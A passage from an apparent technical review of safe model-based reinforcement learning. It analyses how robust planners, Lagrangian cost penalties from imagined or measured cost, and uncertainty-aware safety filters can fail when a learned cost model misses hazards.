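The robust planner had 3 to 15 times fewer violations than the ordinary one, but slightly lower reward. The paper attributes the difference to planning near hazards, where few sampled plans are safe. Suppose only four are safe. The ordinary planner ranks them first, but it must select 12 elites, so it fills the other eight places with plans it has classified as unsafe. These pull the average towards the hazard, so the next round contains even more unsafe plans. The robust planner fits its next distribution to the four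 safe plans alone.

This remedy works only for violations the classifier detects. If the classifier misses two unsafe plans in the same round, the robust planner treats them as safe, and they make up two of its six elites.

The two agents differ in more than how they search. The robust planner discounts later costs by 0.4 per step, while the ordinary one discounts reward and penalty together by 0.98. Each agent also trained its classifier on its own experience. The robust agent had far fewer violations to learn from, so its advantage is unlikely to come from a better-trained classifier. Still, the results show that an agent's violation count is a poor measure of its cost model, because the planner alone can change that count so much.

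The word "robust" refers to errors in the dynamics. The planner has four or five neural networks that predict the next state, and it runs each plan through all of them. It averages the predicted rewards but takes the worst predicted cost at each step:

$$c(\mathcal X; s_0) = \sum_t \beta^t \max_b\, c\big(s^b_{t+1}\big),$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the plan, $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that network $b$ predicts, and β is the discount of 0.4. Suppose the true path just enters the circle, and each of four networks has an independent 31% chance of placing the robot inside. The chance that at least one of them does so is 77%, and a single one is enough to reject the plan.

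All the networks' predictions go to the same cost classifier $c$, so if it scores the inside of the circle as safe, the highest cost over four networks is still 0. Taking the maximum can also increase false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe states and its errors are independent, a safe plan with eight steps and four networks has a 28% chance of being rejected. If the errors are strongly correlated, the chance would be much closer to 1%.

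### A price on cost cannot replace a missing prediction

An agent that learns a penalty weight on cost can respond to episodes that incur cost by raising the weight. Shmueli and Shperberg give a counterexample in which this fails completely. An agent chooses once between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action, with reward 1 and cost 1, under a cost limit of 0. The model predicts both rewards correctly, but it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions because its data contained no violation.

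With a price of β, the policy maximises predicted reward minus β times predicted cost:

$$\text{safe: } 0 - \beta \cdot 0 = 0, \qquad \text{unsafe: } 1 - \beta \cdot 0 = 1.$$

The unsafe action scores higher at every penalty weight. The agent takes it and incurs a real cost of 1, so the penalty weight rises by a fixed step α. The agent then makes the same choice again, so the weight keeps rising without limit while the policy stays unsafe. The real cost shows that something is wrong, but no change to the policy would lower the cost the model predicts.

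Even a very weak cost signal would change this result. If the model predicted a cost of 0.01 for the unsafe action, that action's score would be 1 − 0.01β, and the policy would switch to the safe action once the penalty weight β exceeded 100. With the step size that Shmueli and Shperberg use in their experiments, β would take about 2.5 million episodes to reach 100. If instead the model wrongly predicted a cost of 0.02 for the safe action and 0 for the unsafe one, raising β would only strengthen the preference for the unsafe action.

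The agent in these experiments uses cost advantages, which measure how much more cost an action leads to than the critic expected, instead of raw predicted costs. It rescales these advantages in every batch to a standard deviation of 1, so understating every cost by the same factor does no harm. But if the cost head's outputs contain only small random errors, the rescaling can enlarge them, and a higher weight on cost then makes the policy follow noise.

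Shmueli and Shperberg also prove that if the Lagrange multiplier converges to a finite value, the expected real cost is within the limit. This is consistent with the counterexample, where the multiplier never converges.

A Lagrange multiplier that keeps rising does not prove that the cost head is failing to predict costs. In the StarCraft battles with a limit of zero losses, some losses nearly always occur, so the multiplier can only rise, even if the model predicts them well. The actual cost is more informative. In one of the robot tasks, the multiplier climbed to 0.64 while cost was above the limit of 25, then came down after cost fell below the limit.

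A rising penalty weight and a persistently high cost can occur together even when the cost head detects costs. Shmueli and Shperberg tested a controller that sets the weight from the current excess cost, its running total and its latest change. In the battle of eight marines against eight, the weight passed 8 within 600 interactions, before the agents had learned to fight, and they learned to avoid combat instead. But the cost function also charges for surviving marines if enemies remain at the end, so avoiding combat incurred the maximum cost of 8 per episode, which kept the weight high. Runs with a moderate fixed weight reduced the average cost to 1.75, compared with 5.28 for agents that ignored cost, which showed that the cost head could detect costs.

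### Prices from imagined and from measured cost

The penalty weight on cost rises only when the cost used to update it is too high. SafeDreamer's background version updates the weight from imagined cost, so violations that the world model misses keep it low. The online version with a penalty weight uses the cost of real episodes, but it caps the weight at 0.1. The weight also affects only how the planner ranks plans it has already accepted. A plan with a missed violation has a low predicted cost, so it loses little in that ranking whatever the weight.

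Shmueli and Shperberg compared the two sources of the penalty in a battle between two teams of eight marines, with a limit of zero losses. The table shows results from near the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| How the price is set | Cost per episode | Battles won | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| From imagined cost | 2.49 ± 0.43 | 95% | 0.22 |
| From measured cost | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 95% | 0.54 |
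| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 ± 0.20 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 ± 0.95 | 63% | 0 |

No rule met the limit. The average cost is lower with the measured price, but the difference of 0.44 is about the same as the spread between runs within each group. With three runs per group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The difference in price is much clearer, but the model's underestimate of cost explains only part of it. Since the limit was zero, each price grew in proportion to the costs used to update it, so the imagined costs must have averaged about 40% of the measured ones. But under the measured price, the model's imagined cost was about 67% of the real cost. The rest of the difference probably arises because one rule uses the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, while the other uses a discounted estimate that often starts partway through an episode, after some losses have already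 happened.

On the two-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, runs on the current version of the code ended with an average cost of 10.2 when the penalty was based on measured cost and 87.0 when it was based on imagined cost, with three runs for each. Only one of the three runs using imagined cost met the limit. With a limit of 5, the average cost was again higher using imagined cost, at 29.1 compared with 18.2, but two of those three runs met the limit, compared with one of the three using measured cost. The results somewhat favor measured cost but are not conclusive.

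Using measured cost also has a disadvantage, because the penalty on cost rises only after real violations. In a task with a four-legged robot, Shmueli and Shperberg's agent exceeded its cost limit of 25 by a total of about 14,500 units over the first million steps, an average of about 14.5 per 1,000 steps. Much of this excess accumulated while the penalty was still rising.

### What pessimism can repair

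A pessimistic agent adds caution wherever its model is uncertain. This can correct for a missed cost only if the miss shows up as uncertainty, and different methods measure different kinds of uncertainty.

| Source of caution | What makes the agent cautious | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several dynamics models, worst cost | At least one model predicts a state that the cost model flags | A hazard that the cost model scores as safe |
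| Several cost models, worst cost | At least one cost model flags the state | A hazard that all of them score as safe |
| Unfamiliar transitions count as failures | The model is uncertain about what an action will do | A familiar or predictable transition into a hazard |
| Adaptive margin | Recent observations differ from the predictions | A hazard that causes no such difference |

An obvious extension of the robust planner is to train several cost models and use the highest prediction. Suppose five models are each trained on a random 80% of the recorded episodes, and only one episode contains a drive through the circle. There is a 67% chance that some of the models train on that episode and others do not, so they may well disagree about the circle. The chance that the episode is in none of their training data is only about 0.03%. If even one model learns from it, the highest prediction will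 mark the circle as costly.

If no episode contains a violation, every cost in the training data is 0, so all five models learn to predict 0 for the recorded states. Nothing in the data makes them disagree inside the circle. Random differences between the networks may produce some disagreement in states missing from the data, but the designer cannot rely on it. Cost models can therefore agree closely even when none of them has learned the hazard.

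*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this problem by treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous. It extends the latent safety filter described earlier, which checks whether the robot can still avoid every state that a failure classifier flags. The new filter also checks whether the robot can avoid transitions on which the world model is too uncertain, and conformal calibration sets the uncertainty threshold. Seo et al. report that, in simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter detected potentially unsafe situations in advance and steered the robot back to safe, familiar actions.

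This can protect the robot from a hazard even when no violation has been recorded. If the robot has never driven on the northern half of the floor and the model's predictions there are uncertain, the filter keeps it out, whether or not that half contains a circle and whatever cost the cost head predicts.

However, the filter responds to uncertainty about movement, not about harm. If the floor inside the circle has the same grip as the floor outside, the dynamics models may agree exactly on how the robot will cross the circle, even though it has never done so. The filter then won't intervene. It also won't intervene if the robot has often crossed the circle, because those transitions are familiar, even if the recorded costs are wrong or the penalty is so rare that none of the crossings incurred one.

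Compression can also make an unfamiliar scene look familiar. If moving a hazard barely changes the latent state, as in Mootz and colleagues' maze, an uncertainty estimate computed from that state barely changes either.

The filter can wrongly flag places that are new but safe. If its threshold also flags 5% of familiar transitions, and the flags are independent, a familiar plan of 15 steps has a 54% chance of containing at least one flag. A designer therefore has to check the false-alarm rate over whole plans as well as single steps. Refusing unfamiliar actions also prevents the robot from collecting the data that would make them familiar. During training, someone has to allow supervised exploration, or the robot may never learn that a safe shortcut exists.

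Cao and Bansal's adaptive filter instead becomes more cautious when recent observations differ from the model's predictions. If the robot's wheels slip near the circle, the filter considers a wider range of next states. That range may include positions inside the circle, so the filter can stop the robot before it enters.

But the filter must still identify which of those positions are dangerous. If its failure classifier scores the inside of the circle as safe, a wider range only adds more positions that look safe. And if the robot drives into the circle as the model predicted, the range stays narrow because the observations match the predictions.
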